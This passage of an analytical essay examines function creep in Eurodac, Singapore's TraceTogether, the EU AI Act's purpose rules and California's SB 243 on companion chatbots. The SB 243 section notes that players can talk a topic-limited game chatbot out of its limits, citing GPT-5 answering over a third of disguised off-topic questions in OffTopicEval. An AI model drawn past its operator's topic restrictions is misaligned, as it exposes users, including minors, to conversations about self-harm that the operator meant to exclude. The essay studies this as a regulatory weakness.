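| 2024 | June 2026 | The same, plus migration control, resettlement and child protection | Fingerprints, facial images, names, nationalities, dates of birth | 6 |

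The European Commission proposed giving police access to Eurodac in 2009, dropped the proposal, and revived it in 2012, when the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the Commission hadn't shown why asylum seekers should be singled out. The final version requires police to search certain other databases first and to have reasonable grounds to think that Eurodac will help in a specific case.

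The 2024 regulation expanded Eurodac's purpose further. Peers (2024), a legal scholar, writes that the system previously supported the Dublin system, with some police access, and that its purpose now includes supporting the asylum system generally. The regulation also lists controlling irregular immigration and identifying people who are staying illegally (European Union, 2024). According to the European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation*, countries must now register people rescued at sea and refugees resettled from abroad, among others.

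By Koops's definition, this isn't a clear case of function creep, because legislators debated and published each extension. The people in the database probably saw it differently. Someone who applied for asylum in 2010 gave their fingerprints under a law that mentioned only asylum. Eurodac normally kept applicants' fingerprints for ten years, so that person's would usually still have been there when the police gained access in 2015.

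The AI Now Institute's essay on function creep argues that it depends on politics as well as technical properties, though most definitions mention only the latter. Eurodac's expansion required both technical capability and political support. Fingerprint matching identifies murder suspects as readily as asylum applicants, so police access required no new kind of matching. But politics delayed that access until twelve years after the database's launch.

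### TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged coded Bluetooth signals when close together, and each phone recorded its encounters. If a user caught Covid-19, health officials collected the record and warned the people in it. Several ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. The Workers' Party (2021), Singapore's main opposition party, says they had done so by mid-2020. By January 2021 the participation rate was 78% (Mothership, 2021).

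On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. The minister of state for home affairs replied that they could obtain it, like any other data, for criminal investigations (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code gave them this power. It lets an officer order a copy of computer data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation (quoted in Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*). The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. According to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, the police power also covered the national check-in system and a tracing device for migrant workers.

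The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told parliament that the police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation. He admitted that he had forgotten about the code when he gave the earlier assurances.

The promise had been wrong from the first day because the police power was older than the app, and nobody had extended the system. An inspector who read the privacy statement and examined the software would have found only a contact-tracing tool. Anyone who relies on a use restriction therefore also has to check which other laws override it.

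On 8 January, the government acknowledged its error and promised a law in a statement from the digital ministry, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). It brought an urgent bill to parliament on 1 February, and parliament passed it the next day. The law limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual crimes, and made unauthorised use a crime.

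Giam (2021), an opposition member, asked during the debate whether the police would keep their access after the pandemic (*TraceTogether and police investigations*). Balakrishnan had said in January that the personal data should be eliminated by then. In February 2023 the government shut the system down and said it had deleted the data, except for records from a murder case in May 2020. If that is true, the government kept its second promise, to delete the data, almost completely, unlike its first.

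The 2021 law narrowed the system by taking away most of the access that the police legally had. But it also authorised a use that ministers had told the public would never happen, so the system was still broader than the one they had described.

A different design would have made the question less important. Many other countries used a system from Apple and Google that gave no authority a list of who had met whom, so police with the same legal power would have had much less data to request.

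### How the AI Act uses purpose

The AI Act classifies models mainly by their capabilities and systems mainly by the purpose their providers intend. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

The Commission explained the test for models in guidelines published in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But it must also be able to do a wide range of tasks. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech is therefore not general-purpose, even though it exceeds the threshold and outputs text, and neither is a chess model trained with the same number of operations. A developer can thus avoid these duties by keeping a large model narrow.

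A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a company that turns a general model into a legal assistant will rarely exceed the threshold. The rules for the finished system may still apply to the company.

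Those rules are strictest for high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts and toys. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Any other use that people could reasonably predict is "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

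This creates a problem with products that can do almost anything, because a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by never mentioning a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) aim to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. This is a sensible approach to products like Claude Code, whose name said little about what it could do. But the guidelines aren't binding, and providers make the initial judgement about whether their own systems are high-risk.

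Once a system is on the market, Article 25 gives the provider's duties to any deployer or other party that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 25 doesn't prevent function creep in general. If a supermarket starts using its demand forecasts to plan advertising as well as orders, the article doesn't apply, because neither purpose is on the list. A system could go through several such changes and end up far from its original purpose without ever needing a new assessment.

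### From sorting enquiries to ranking applicants

Suppose a hotel company buys a tool that reads messages sent to its jobs inbox. The tool labels each message as a question about pay, a request for a form, or a job application, and forwards it to the right department. The manual describes the tool as a mail sorter and tells customers not to use it to evaluate candidates.

Annex III of the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, but the Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Forwarding mail to the right department probably qualifies for this exception. The supplier would have to document that conclusion and register the tool in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but the law firm Cooley reports that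 legislators kept a simplified version.

A year later, 200 people apply for five jobs. The tool decides where to forward each application by scoring how well the application matches each vacancy, and a manager notices the scores in a log. The manager sorts the applicants by score and interviews the top 20, and nobody reads the other 180 applications.

The tool has the same model and receives the same kind of messages, but the company now uses it to evaluate candidates. The exception no longer applies, because the score determines who gets an interview. Having a manager choose the five winners doesn't restore the exception. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final one.

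Under Article 25, the hotel company would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before using it this way.

The original supplier would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would normally have to give the hotel company documents, a description of known failures and access for testing. But the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts suppliers that clearly specified that their system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, as this supplier did in its manual. The hotel company would therefore have to assess a model it didn't build, with no right under this article to the supplier's documents.

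A well-advised company would stop ranking applicants or buy a product made for ranking them. A less careful one might not realise it had changed the system's purpose, because the change took one click on a column heading. Regulators would probably not notice either unless a rejected applicant complained.

### Which duties apply at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the hotel company has none of these duties yet. They were due to start on 2 August, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late, some national authorities didn't exist yet, and companies would have faced much higher costs.

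| AI Act rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems for making sexual images of people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk purposes such as hiring, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
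| Duties for AI safety components in products | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system is also exempt if it is on the market or in service before the duties for it start, unless its design later changes significantly. If the hotel company begins ranking applicants in 2026 and then leaves the tool unchanged, it could probably continue after December 2027 without the new duties. If it begins in 2028, the exemption probably wouldn't apply, because the tool would only then become high-risk. The delay thus gives companies a reason to widen the uses of their systems early. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

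Other laws already apply to the ranking. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone, and rejecting 180 people without reading their applications looks like such a decision. It also forbids organisations to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original. However, national or EU legislation can authorise an incompatible purpose, so the rule constrains a hotel more than a parliament.

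### A law that depends on a topic limit

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are under 18 to take a break.

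The law as passed in 2025 exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. It also exempts video game characters, but only if they are limited to replies about the game. They must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on anything else unrelated to the game.

The customer-service exemption depends on how people use the bot, but the video-game exemption depends on what the bot can do, which is much harder to guarantee. A blacksmith character with a few hundred fixed lines about swords would clearly qualify. If the studio later connects the blacksmith to a general-purpose model and tells it to talk only about swords, the limit becomes an instruction that players can try to get around. GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised off-topic questions in *OffTopicEval*. SB 243 doesn't specify how rare such failures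 must be, and read literally, it doesn't exempt a blacksmith that one persistent player can draw into a conversation about self-harm.

Without the exemption, the blacksmith would count as a companion chatbot only if it could meet social needs and sustain a relationship. The same update might well add those abilities, since players like characters who remember them.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the studio has a financial reason to test its topic limit. It could also meet the duties without relying on the exemption, by adding a disclosure and a crisis procedure. This would probably cost less than proving that a language model cannot discuss a topic, and it would protect players when the topic limit fails.

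### Whether law restrains expansion or approves it

One view of these histories is that law slows expansion and makes it public. Police had to wait until 2015 to search Eurodac, and then had to meet conditions. In Singapore, a question in parliament revealed the problem, and a law followed within a month. Even a broken rule can be useful, because it leaves no doubt that there was a breach. In 2021, police in the German city of Mainz obtained the details of 21 restaurant guests from Luca, a Covid check-in app, although federal law reserved such data for tracing infections. The prosecutors apologised.

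The opposing view is that a system's uses expand first and the law then makes the expansion legitimate. Both revisions of Eurodac added purposes. Singapore's law explicitly permitted the police to do something ministers had ruled out. Legislators postponed the AI Act's rule on changed purposes before it began to apply.

The evidence fits both views, but over different periods. A legal limit can restrain officials for years, as Eurodac's did, but the institutions that set that limit changed it twice in two decades. Legislation addresses part of Koops's objection, because a parliament that votes on a new purpose has acknowledged the change. But the vote doesn't show that the new purpose is a good one, or that an earlier assessment of the system still holds. In a safety case, a purpose written into law is therefore more useful for detecting that a system's scope has changed than for predicting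 that it won't.

Eurodac and TraceTogether can't show how often systems expand. Scholars and journalists write about them because they expanded or turned out to be broader than promised, while a database that did one job for twenty years and then closed gets little attention. Twenty collected cases of function creep could come from 25 systems or from 2,000. Some function creep also goes unnoticed, which biases the record in the other direction.

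A better estimate would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. For example, dozens of governments launched contact-tracing apps in 2020, and a researcher could check for each one whether the police had legal access, whether they used it, and whether the data was deleted. The EU's database may eventually allow a similar check for AI, since providers will have to register even the listed systems that they consider exempt. The database would still miss a company like the hotel chain, which changed its tool's purpose without telling anyone.
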